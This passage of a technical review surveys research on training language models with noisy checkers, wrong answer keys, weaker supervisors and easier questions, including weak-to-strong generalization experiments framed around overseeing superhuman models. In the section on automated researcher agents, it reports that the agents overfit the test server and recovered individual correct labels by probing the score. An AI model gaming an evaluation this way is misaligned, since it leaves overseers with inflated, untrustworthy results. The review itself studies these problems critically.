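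Rad and colleagues say that J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps, which is about right at this stage but too optimistic later. Once only 5% of responses are wrong, the model improves 26% as fast with the same checker as with a perfect one. The standard deviation of a perfect checker's rewards shrinks as the model improves, which enlarges the scores of the few remaining mistakes, while the noisy checker keeps rejecting 20% of right responses. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth takes about 10 times as many steps with a perfect checker, and about 100 times as many with any checker that sometimes rejects right responses.

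### The test on Python tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight responses per problem. They ran each response against a test suite, then changed some verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

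| Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative, as the equation predicts. The sizes of these changes fit less well. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much larger than any of the gains, although the equation predicts slow change when J is close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew longer as the model got worse. Responses over the length limit got no reward even if they were heading toward a right answer, which would have lowered the true J.

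Two of the checkers had J = 0.3, and the one that wrongly rejected responses did better than the one that wrongly accepted them. Rad and colleagues connect this with their results for late training, but those results imply the opposite, since wrong rejections are what slows late progress. The equation does predict the difference early in training. At 13% accuracy, the gap between the scores of right and wrong responses is about 1.55 with the over-strict checker and 0.68 with the over-lenient one. Above 50% accuracy, the over-lenient checker gives the larger gap. Developers mostly train on questions that models usually get wrong, so wrongly accepting responses is likely to do more harm than wrongly rejecting them.

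The experiment did not establish that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the runs would have ended. They had also switched off a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With that penalty on, their equation predicts that training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that a weaker signal from the checker permanently leaves a larger share of wrong responses.

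### What happens when the key itself is wrong

In the Python test, each verdict had its own chance of being wrong, so the checker might reject a right response once and accept the same response the next time. A wrong answer key, however, gives the same wrong verdict every time.

Suppose the key for one question is wrong and the checker compares each response with it accurately. The checker never accepts a right response, so a = 0. It accepts the wrong responses that match the key. If these make up a share w of all wrong responses, then b = w and J = −w. So J is negative on this question, however accurate the rest of the key is.

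Suppose 800 of 1,000 training questions have correct keys and 200 have wrong ones. If responses are compared with the keys accurately, J is 1 on each of the 800. If 10% of the model's wrong responses match the key on each of the other 200, J is −0.1 there. The average J is 0.78, so a developer who measured only the average would expect steady improvement. But on the 200 questions with wrong keys, more training pushes the model further from the right answer.

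When only one response in a group of eight matches the answer key, it scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38, even if the key is wrong and some of those seven are right. Rad and colleagues' equation treats all wrong responses alike, which is inaccurate here, but training rewards only the answer in the key, and the model eventually settles on it.

If the model never gives the keyed answer, w is 0, the checker rejects every answer, and the question has no effect. Filtering out tasks where the model never succeeds removes these harmless cases, so J is negative on the wrong keys that remain.

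This argument treats each question separately, but a language model learns from all its questions at once. If it could learn only a single general method, 200 wrong keys scattered among 1,000 questions would act much like random errors, because no single method would reproduce them, and the model would learn the method that fits the other 800. A large model that sees the same questions several times can instead learn a separate answer to each. The same wrong keys could therefore be nearly harmless to the first model but damage the second, which is one reason to run experiments on real faulty keys, as Zhu and Kang did. Wrong keys that share a pattern, such as the same misread term in every query, are worse, because even a model limited to one general method can learn the pattern.

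### Right answers that the model never gives

The equation also implies that, regardless of noise, training changes nothing if every response is wrong, because p is then 1 and the factor (1 − p)² is zero. Rad and colleagues see this as consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

Progress is very slow well before that limit. With a perfect checker, σ = √(p(1 − p)) and the equation becomes

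dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Training is fastest when the model is right half the time. Progress is about 127 times slower when it is right once in 100 attempts, and about 125,000 times slower when it is right once in 10,000. In practice, at a success rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight responses contains a right one, and the model learns nothing about the right answer from the rest. A noisy checker still accepts some wrong responses in those groups, so training shifts the model from some wrong answers to others.

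A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so p is never exactly 1, and in practice the limit depends on how many responses a developer can sample. The equation also leaves out any effect of one question on another. A model that gets better at algebra on easier problems might then solve a harder one for the first time, and the developer could reinforce that success. The limit is firm for a question that nothing else in training helps with, but it may be much weaker for one that shares methods with easier questions.

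### How a student can correct its teacher

Many faulty labels come from a weaker model or a crude rule. Lang and colleagues point out that these errors aren't random, because the same input always gets the same label. They worked out when a stronger student model can still correct such a teacher, using film reviews as their example. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. It can therefore mislabel a favourable review that praises a horrible villain.

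A student that only counts words can copy this teacher perfectly by counting the same two words, but it is then no better than the teacher. Copying is harder for a student that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning, in which paraphrases lie close together. If this student labels the villain review negative, it will probably label paraphrases of that review negative too. Some of those paraphrases contain "incredible" instead of "horrible", and the teacher correctly labelled them positive. Training penalises the student for each of these paraphrases it labels negative, which discourages it from repeating the teacher's mistake on the villain review.

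The argument needs the student to treat most paraphrases alike, a property that Lang and colleagues call robustness. It also needs enough links between correctly and wrongly labelled reviews, which they call expansion and measure with a number c. If c is 0.85, for instance, then a large group containing 40% of the correctly labelled reviews must have paraphrases among at least 34% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student that fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, the result is

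student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. Without expansion, c is 0 and the student's error could be as high as the disagreement plus all of the teacher's error. Once c exceeds two-thirds, the last term is negative, and the student must be closer to the truth than to the teacher's labels.

Lang and colleagues checked this on IMDb reviews, with a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained representation. Among negative reviews that the teacher had labelled, they measured c at about 0.85. The teacher was wrong on 11% of these, and a tighter version of the bound limited the student's error to 5%. The student's worst error in five runs was 4%. Among positive reviews, c was only about 0.50 and the teacher was wrong on 33%. The bound there was 37%, so the theory did not guarantee that the student would improve on the teacher, and in its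 worst run the student was wrong on 35%.

The same reasoning covers reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. If they have paraphrases among the labelled reviews, and most of those labels are correct, a robust student will apply the correct labels to them too. The student's worst error on unlabelled reviews was 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In both cases the extra information came from pretraining, where the student had already learned which sentences have similar meanings.

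Several of these assumptions are doubtful for language models on hard tasks. The theory requires the teacher to be right more than half the time on each class of labelled example, and a weak teacher may not be. A teacher that is wrong about a whole topic will mislabel every paraphrase of a question about it, so there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the mistake. It is also unclear what counts as a paraphrase of a mathematics problem, because changing one word can change the method. When a developer trains all of a large model's weights, rather than just a linear classifier on top, the model may memorise the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues also had to estimate c with a rough search, because finding the true worst case is computationally infeasible.

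### When disagreement measures the gain

For tasks whose answer is a number, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simpler result. They wanted to explain an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model trained on a weak model's labels outperformed it. Measuring every difference as an average squared difference, they showed that

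student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's disagreement with teacher

So the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer can measure this disagreement without knowing any correct answers.

For example, suppose two questions both have the true answer 1.0, and the student represents them identically, so it must give both the same number. The teacher answers 1.6 and 0.8. The student fits those labels best by answering 1.2 to both. The teacher's average squared error is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20, and the disagreement between student and teacher is 0.16. The student's error is 0.04, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement. The student's error is lower because it couldn't reproduce the difference between the teacher's two answers, and that difference was all error.

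Now suppose the true answers are 1.6 and 0.8, so the teacher is perfect. The student still answers 1.2 to both and still disagrees with the teacher by 0.16, but now the whole 0.16 is error that the student has added. The developer cannot tell from the size of the disagreement which case applies. Charikar and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that the student's representation can express the correct answers exactly. They also prove a version for students that can only come close, but that version adds a penalty proportional to the square root of the remaining error. If the best possible student has an error of 0.01, the penalty is on the order of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain.

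The proof also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, so disagreement caused by poor training doesn't count as improvement. And it assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that the average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when a developer trains only the last linear layer of a network, but generally fails when the developer trains the whole network, as is common with language models. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to how language models train. Mulgund and Pabbaraju accept that convexity may fail in most practical cases. To avoid assuming it, they use a weighted average of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

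Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for classification that a student's gain over its teacher can't exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the teacher. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, so a student flexible enough to copy the teacher will lose its advantage if training goes on long enough. A developer could stop training early, but choosing when to stop normally requires a set of questions with correct answers.

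## Experiments with weaker supervisors and easier questions

Researchers can test whether a model learns more than its labels contain by choosing a task whose correct answers they have and withholding some of them from the model. They can train the model on a weaker model's labels, or train it on correct labels for easy questions and test it on hard ones. They can then use the withheld answers to grade the model, and to train a second copy to see how well it would have done with correct labels.

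### A small model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues started the work on weak supervisors at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned about future models that produce work people can't judge, such as a million-line program. No such model existed in December 2023, so they had a small model stand in for the person and a larger one for the future model.

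First they trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for part of a dataset and had it label another part. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when the labels are good. Their measure of success compares the three scores:

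performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%, the student has recovered 15 of the 25 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it. The measure becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. With a ceiling of 65%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the result by 20 points.

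### Language, chess and human preferences

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing, but the margin depended on the task.

The best results came from 22 language benchmarks, which Burns and colleagues converted to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. Larger students recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half.

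On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the trend was reversed, and larger students recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor. Students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly their own size, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. Training on the weak labels left some students worse than the same model with no puzzle training. It helped to use smaller steps, in which the supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest student.

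The third task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Intermediate models didn't help. Training the student to predict the text of the conversations, with the preferences removed, added roughly 10 to 20 points. However, people or stronger models had written some of those responses, so the extra text may have contained information that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

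### Letting the student trust its own answer

Burns and colleagues saw students begin to copy their supervisors' mistakes, as the theory predicts for a flexible student that trains too long. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had trained on all the data once.

To discourage copying, they added a confidence loss. In ordinary training on a yes-or-no question, the target is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes. The new target mixes in the student's own verdict, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no:

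target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student follows the supervisor at the start and relies more on its own answers later. Suppose the correct answer is no, the supervisor gives yes a probability of 80%, and the student gives it 20%. Ordinary training pulls the student up towards 80%. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded to no, the target is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0% = 20%. This matches the student's current probability, so the supervisor's mistake has no effect.

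With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

The added information comes from pretraining, which has already given the student much of the answer. The weak labels indicate which question to answer. If the student were confident in wrong answers, the same formula would reinforce them even when the supervisor was right. The method also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as yes, which assumes that the developer knows how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only when there are few possible answers, so it would not carry over directly to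 writing proofs or programs.

### Training on easy questions only

A developer can avoid wrong labels by training a model only on questions that people answer reliably, and hope that it applies what it learns to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with seven definitions of difficulty. Six are based on how people see the question: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and of the answer. The seventh measures how hard the question is for smaller models to learn. Questions that are hard by one definition are often not hard by another, but models scored lower on the harder questions under every definition.

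Their measure also differs from performance gap recovered. It starts from the large model's own score with no labelled examples, not from a weaker supervisor's score:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

The measured benefit of weak supervision depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the student scored 75%, its supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 85%, so the performance gap recovered is 60%. But if the student could already score 74% from a plain prompt before training, weak supervision would have added one point out of a possible eleven, or 9%. Hase and colleagues chose their measure because they found that untrained large models often did much better than trained small ones.

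On science, general knowledge and arithmetic questions, Llama-2-70B usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. For college science and mathematics, high-school questions worked almost as well as college ones. The model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade science questions as examples in the prompt, and 57% with third-grade questions. When the researchers assumed that 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones were wrong, training on easy labels gave better results on hard questions than training on hard labels. An error rate near 20% is realistic, judging by the audits of Humanity's Last Exam.

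These experiments used only about ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for training. A model can't learn college physics from 160 questions, easy or hard, so the score from training on hard questions is a modest upper bound. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They reject the narrower explanation that the examples only teach the answer format, because trivially simple examples in the right format gave different results.

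Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with far more data. They trained models on up to 50,000 easy chess puzzles, with difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse. A few easy examples may bring out existing skill, while thousands may shift the model towards easy positions, but no experiment here has tested this by varying the amount of data.

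### Learning to mark instead of to solve

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) suspected that the ability to judge solutions would carry over to hard questions better than the ability to write solutions. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to 5. They trained models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, but gave them the questions from levels 4 and 5 without solutions.

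Leaving the hard levels out of training only slightly reduced accuracy at writing solutions. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of the 500 test problems after training on only the easy levels and 35.4% after training on all levels. Sun and colleagues then trained a second model to mark solutions, also on easy problems only. The first model wrote 1,024 solutions to each test problem, and a vote weighted by the second model's marks determined the final answer. This method solved 52.5% of the problems. A plain majority vote solved at most 46.0%, but used only 256 solutions per problem. The advantage of weighted voting over plain voting grew on harder problems.

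The marker also worked for programming problems. After training on introductory problems, it picked the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of 300 interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

Sun and colleagues next used the marker as a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter solver on both easy and hard questions. They did this twice, starting from a different collection of written solutions each time.

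| Training of the 7-billion-parameter solver | Levels 1–3 solved | Levels 4–5 solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions (PRM800K) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the marker | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Imitation of easy solutions (MetaMath) | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the marker | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
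| Imitation of solutions at all levels (MetaMath) | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The 34.0% score is the paper's main reinforcement learning result because it beats the 33.0% scored by an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the gain came from easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test has about 262 hard problems. The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% therefore means the model solved three more hard problems, compared with about 23 more easy ones. With the PRM800K solutions, it solved about seven more hard problems. The evidence that marking carries over to hard problems is much stronger for choosing among many attempts than for training a better solver.

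The solver also trained on solutions written by stronger models, GPT-4 for PRM800K and ChatGPT for MetaMath, so the "supervision on easy problems" included imitating them.

### Smaller models and longer tasks

Later work has repeated the basic effect in other settings. Yao and colleagues, who proved the limit on how far a student can outdo its teacher, trained much smaller models, with up to about a billion parameters, to pick the less harmful of two responses. Better supervisors produced better students. The confidence of larger models also tended to match their accuracy less well, which matters for any method that trusts the student when it is confident.

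*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) moved from single answers to tasks that take many steps, such as carrying out experiments in a simulated science laboratory. The student, Llama3-8B, learned from a weaker model's attempts, including failed ones. It consistently outperformed its supervisor and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of the ceiling, a model that imitated expert attempts. When the researchers arranged the weak model's attempts in a tree and searched it for the best combination of steps, the student beat the ceiling. The student can evidently do better than imitate experts, so a recovery above 100% can mean that the ceiling was low.

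### AI agents that search for better methods

The largest reported improvement came from automated research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the problem to nine agents running on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, trained models, shared findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Both had to choose the better of two chat responses, the kind of task on which the original experiments had produced poor results.

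Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of their methods extracted the student's existing judgements and determined when to rely on them over the supervisor's. One method, which recovered 78%, prompted the untrained student for its preference in several wordings and with the responses in both orders. It then estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, combined the two sets of judgements into new labels, and trained the student on them. Like Dawid and Skene's method for human labellers, it estimates reliability without an answer key. Another method, which recovered 93%, favoured versions of the student that made the same choice when the two responses were swapped.

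The 97% probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they could retrain from many random starting points and keep the version that scored best. Some worked out individual correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a tuning set, and that none of them had predicted these tricks.

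They therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents hadn't used in the search. The best method worked on both, although the researchers retuned its settings, which requires some way of scoring the results. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's judgements before training were much worse. In a third trial, they applied the method based on several wordings to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system and its own preference data. This improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to weak preferences in the untrained model and suspect that better questioning would draw out stronger ones.

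Both failures occurred where the untrained student didn't clearly favor any answer. This fits the view that these methods bring out abilities the student already has, and suggests that they will help least on tasks the student can't already partly do.

The results of automated searches in other areas of machine learning also depend on the task. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents matched or beat the best human-designed method in 10 of 72 trials, and eight of those were on one task, classifying emotions in text. The 97% result on one dataset is weak evidence that the agents have found a general method for weak supervision, though none of these results rules one out.

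### Whether a small model errs like a person

The main objection to this design is that a small model may be a poor substitute for a human supervisor. Its mistakes come from limited capacity and may be hard for the larger model to predict. People's mistakes follow familiar misconceptions, which a model trained on human writing may easily predict and could therefore learn to repeat.

Burns and colleagues raised this objection and tested it. In one experiment, they kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. The student became far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but improved very little when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so that copying took no skill. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original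 tasks, and training with the confidence loss recovered about 5% instead of about 80%.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. That is encouraging if it holds for human supervisors, but larger models are generally better at predicting what people write, so they may copy more of a human's mistakes. The researchers accept that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, and suggest testing this with schoolchildren as supervisors. That would replace the most doubtful part of the analogy, the use of a small model in place of a human supervisor.

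A second objection is that weak labels may only have to bring out what the student learned in pretraining. Pretraining data contains science quizzes, reviews and arguments about ethics, much of it written by people who knew the answers. No such material would exist for a task beyond human ability. Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether their test questions had appeared in Llama-2's training data, which is a simpler version of the same problem.

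In reply, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on photographs. The students were image models pretrained without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the larger student's frozen representation reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy with correct labels. A smaller student recovered 58%.

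This experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having read the answers. It's only a partial answer, because cats and lorries look different even without labels, and pretraining can learn that difference from the pictures alone. It's less clear that pretraining separates sound proofs from subtly faulty ones in the same way. The experiment also doesn't answer the first objection, because AlexNet's mistakes, too, differ from a person's.

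### Tasks with no ceiling to measure

Every result here depends on correct answers that the researchers held back. On a task that nobody can solve, they could not train the ceiling model or grade the student, so they could not calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered. They could still train a student, and it might perform well, but they could not check this directly.

The hidden answers also helped produce some of the results. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for a final test. Sun and colleagues used accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems to choose which version of each solver to keep. Every score the nine agents received depended on correct labels. Even the weak supervisor usually learned from correct labels, which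 a developer facing an unsolved problem would not have.

Having correct answers helps in deciding when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked raised the gap recovered by 15 points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples raised it by only about 5 points.

A developer could instead mark a model's answers to the hardest questions that people can still answer and assume that the trend continues on harder ones. The chess experiments show that this assumption can fail. Training on easy puzzles improved results on somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more, but performance on the hardest puzzles fell below that of the untrained model. Someone who could mark puzzles only up to 1,500 would have seen only improvement.

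## Experiments that train on wrong answers

The weak supervisors in the earlier experiments were usually right more often than chance, so their labels included many correct answers. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, which first appeared in October 2024, Yao and colleagues removed every correct answer and trained a model on wrong-over-wrong preferences, pairs of wrong answers in which a judge prefers the less wrong one. They used DPO, which doesn't need the preferred response to be correct.

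### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Checking the judge's rankings requires tasks on which some wrong answers are measurably better than others. Yao and colleagues chose four.

| Task | What the model has to do | Score for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Pick names for three blanks that satisfy a set of stated facts | Share of the blanks that are right |
| Shortest path | Find the shortest route between two points in a network | How close the route's length is to the shortest |
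| Biographies | Write the life of a named person | Share of individual claims that Wikipedia supports |
| COM² | Pick the answer to a commonsense question | Plausibility according to a separate model, Vera |

For the shortest path, the score is

1 − (length of proposed route − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

where the longest length is that of the longest route that visits no point twice. If the shortest route is 5 and the longest is 15, a route of 8 scores 0.7 and a route of 11 scores 0.4, so 8 is less wrong than 11.

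Some of these scores are more trustworthy than others. Counting correct blanks is objective, but Vera's plausibility scores can be wrong. A biography has no single correct text, so Yao and colleagues counted one as correct if Wikipedia supported more than 90% of its claims.

### Getting a model to rank mistakes

Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the correct ones, paired up the rest and compared several ways of ranking the two answers in each pair without looking at the correct answer. A random guess would match the scores in the table 50% of the time.

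One method ranks answers by how often each appears among the ten. If a model proposes a route of 8 three times and a route of 11 twice, the method ranks 8 higher. It was right about 56% of the time, and it can't rank biographies, because no two are the same. Another method ranks answers by the probability the model assigned them, measured by adding up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. At best it was right 58.2% of the time.

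The researchers also asked models directly which of two answers was less wrong. They swapped the order, asked again and kept the verdict only if it stayed the same. GPT-4o gave the same verdict both times for 59.8% of pairs, Llama3-8B for 28.6% and GPT-3.5 for 12.8%. Discarding the inconsistent verdicts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.2% to 62.4%.

The best method had a model score each answer from 0 to 5 and then used only pairs with a large gap between the scores. With GPT-4o as judge, this method was right on 64.1% of pairs when the researchers kept the half with the largest gaps. It was right on 70.9% when they kept only the top tenth, which were the pairs GPT-4o could most easily tell apart.

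Models were worst at ranking wrong answers where a developer would most need the rankings. Models that were better at a task tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply on harder network problems and chess puzzles. GPT-4o was also poor at ranking its own mistakes. On its wrong crossword answers, it was right on only 40% of the top tenth of pairs. Llama3-8B, the model that Yao and colleagues later trained, was right 55.8% of the time overall with the same method.

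### What the model learned from the pairs

Each experiment trained Llama3-8B on 4,000 pairs. In some, Llama3-8B had written both answers in each pair, and in others the answers came from all three models. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the settings. The answers that were still wrong also improved, by an average of 7.4 points on the scores in the table.

The best setting raised accuracy by 7.0 points. It used answers from all three models and the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4o's scores. For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong.

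| Task | Before training | Wrong answers only, best setting | Right-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| COM² | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | Not tested |

Training on pairs that prefer a correct answer to a wrong one raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points on average across the three tasks other than biographies. On the same tasks, the best setting that used only wrong answers gained about 6.0 points, roughly half as much.

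Nearly all of the gain from training on wrong answers alone came from shortest paths and biographies, where answers can be wrong by any amount. The other two tasks are multiple choice, and Yao and colleagues suggest that they gained less because this format leaves less room for an answer to be nearly right. On shortest paths, training on wrong answers alone did slightly better than training on right-over-wrong pairs.

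The accuracy of the rankings was only weakly related to how much less wrong the answers became, and not significantly related to how many became correct. Yao and colleagues also ranked pairs using the scores in the table, which makes those rankings perfect by the study's own standard. Training on them raised accuracy by 4.1 points with Llama3-8B's own answers and 4.9 with the mixture, while training on GPT-4o's most confident rankings raised it by 6.0 and 7.0.

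A model may learn more from pairs with a wide gap than from pairs with a narrow one, even if the judge ranks some of them backwards. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to the ranking. For example, training on almost any pairs from these tasks could teach a model to lay out its answer in the expected way.

### Whether wrong answers were enough

Every ranking that Llama3-8B trained on came either from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, or from scores that depend on the correct answers. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can learn from a stronger model's rankings, but it does not show whether a model can improve by ranking its own errors.

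Llama3-8B's own rankings would have been a much weaker signal. If ranking errors were random, Angluin and Laird's rule implies that a judge that is right 55.8% of the time needs about 13 times as many pairs as one that is right 70.9% of the time. A developer with a stronger judge could also use its answers instead. If the judge can't solve the task either, its rankings are probably poor too.

The researchers also used the correct answers to remove correct responses. This makes the training data worse, so it doesn't exaggerate the gain in the obvious way. Yao and colleagues call the setting synthetic and say that developers don't need to avoid right-over-wrong pairs in practice. But the filter also guarantees that every rejected response is wrong, which a developer without an answer key couldn't do. Without the filter, the judge would sometimes rank a wrong answer above a right one, particularly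 on COM², where Llama3-8B was already right two-thirds of the time.

The filter also directs training towards questions the model often gets wrong, because a question with ten wrong answers can supply up to 45 pairs, while one with two can supply only one. The result therefore shows that ranking errors can be useful to a developer who already knows they are errors, but not that the developer could have done without the answer key.

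The tests were also small. The shortest-path test had about 38 questions and the others about 62 each, so the rise from 14.2% to 30.3% means about six more questions answered correctly. With 62 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% can be as high as six points, although sampling several answers to each question reduces it. One-point gains on the multiple-choice tasks therefore can't be distinguished from no gain. The researchers used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary if they repeated the training. The 7.0 is the best of eight settings, so luck is more likely to have raised it than the average of 4.5.

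Chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though its true size is uncertain. Accuracy rose in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and setting, but these are not independent tests because they share the same questions and starting model.

Results were most discouraging on two further datasets, which resemble the work developers buy from experts. On medical questions, accuracy was 56.6% before training and between 54.8% and 56.5% afterwards. On college science problems, it was 10.5% before and between 6.8% and 10.8% afterwards. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of clear degrees of wrongness in these subjects. Two routes can easily be compared by length, but it is harder to say which of two wrong drugs is closer to the right one.

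The method was also fragile. On shortest paths, the researchers tried four alternatives to DPO without retuning the settings. One made the model collapse in all six trials, another made it collapse in four, and the remaining two left it worse than before training.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it can already produce. Several experiments in the paper tested whether the gain from this training came only from practice on the task, in which case training with every preference reversed should help just as much.

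Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings as an easily measured stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

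So the order of the pairs mattered, at least for a simple feature of style. The model also went far beyond the preferred examples, turning almost every word into a heading. Preference training pushes a model in a direction without limiting how far it goes. A model trained to prefer shorter routes could similarly start proposing routes that don't exist.

The effect was much smaller for general quality. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. Training the model to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7.

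A larger experiment copied the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had GPT-4o score responses from large models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, taken from before preference training. For every prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better, without using an answer key or a judge. When they checked this assumption, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels.

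Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from training on the original Tülu 3 data.

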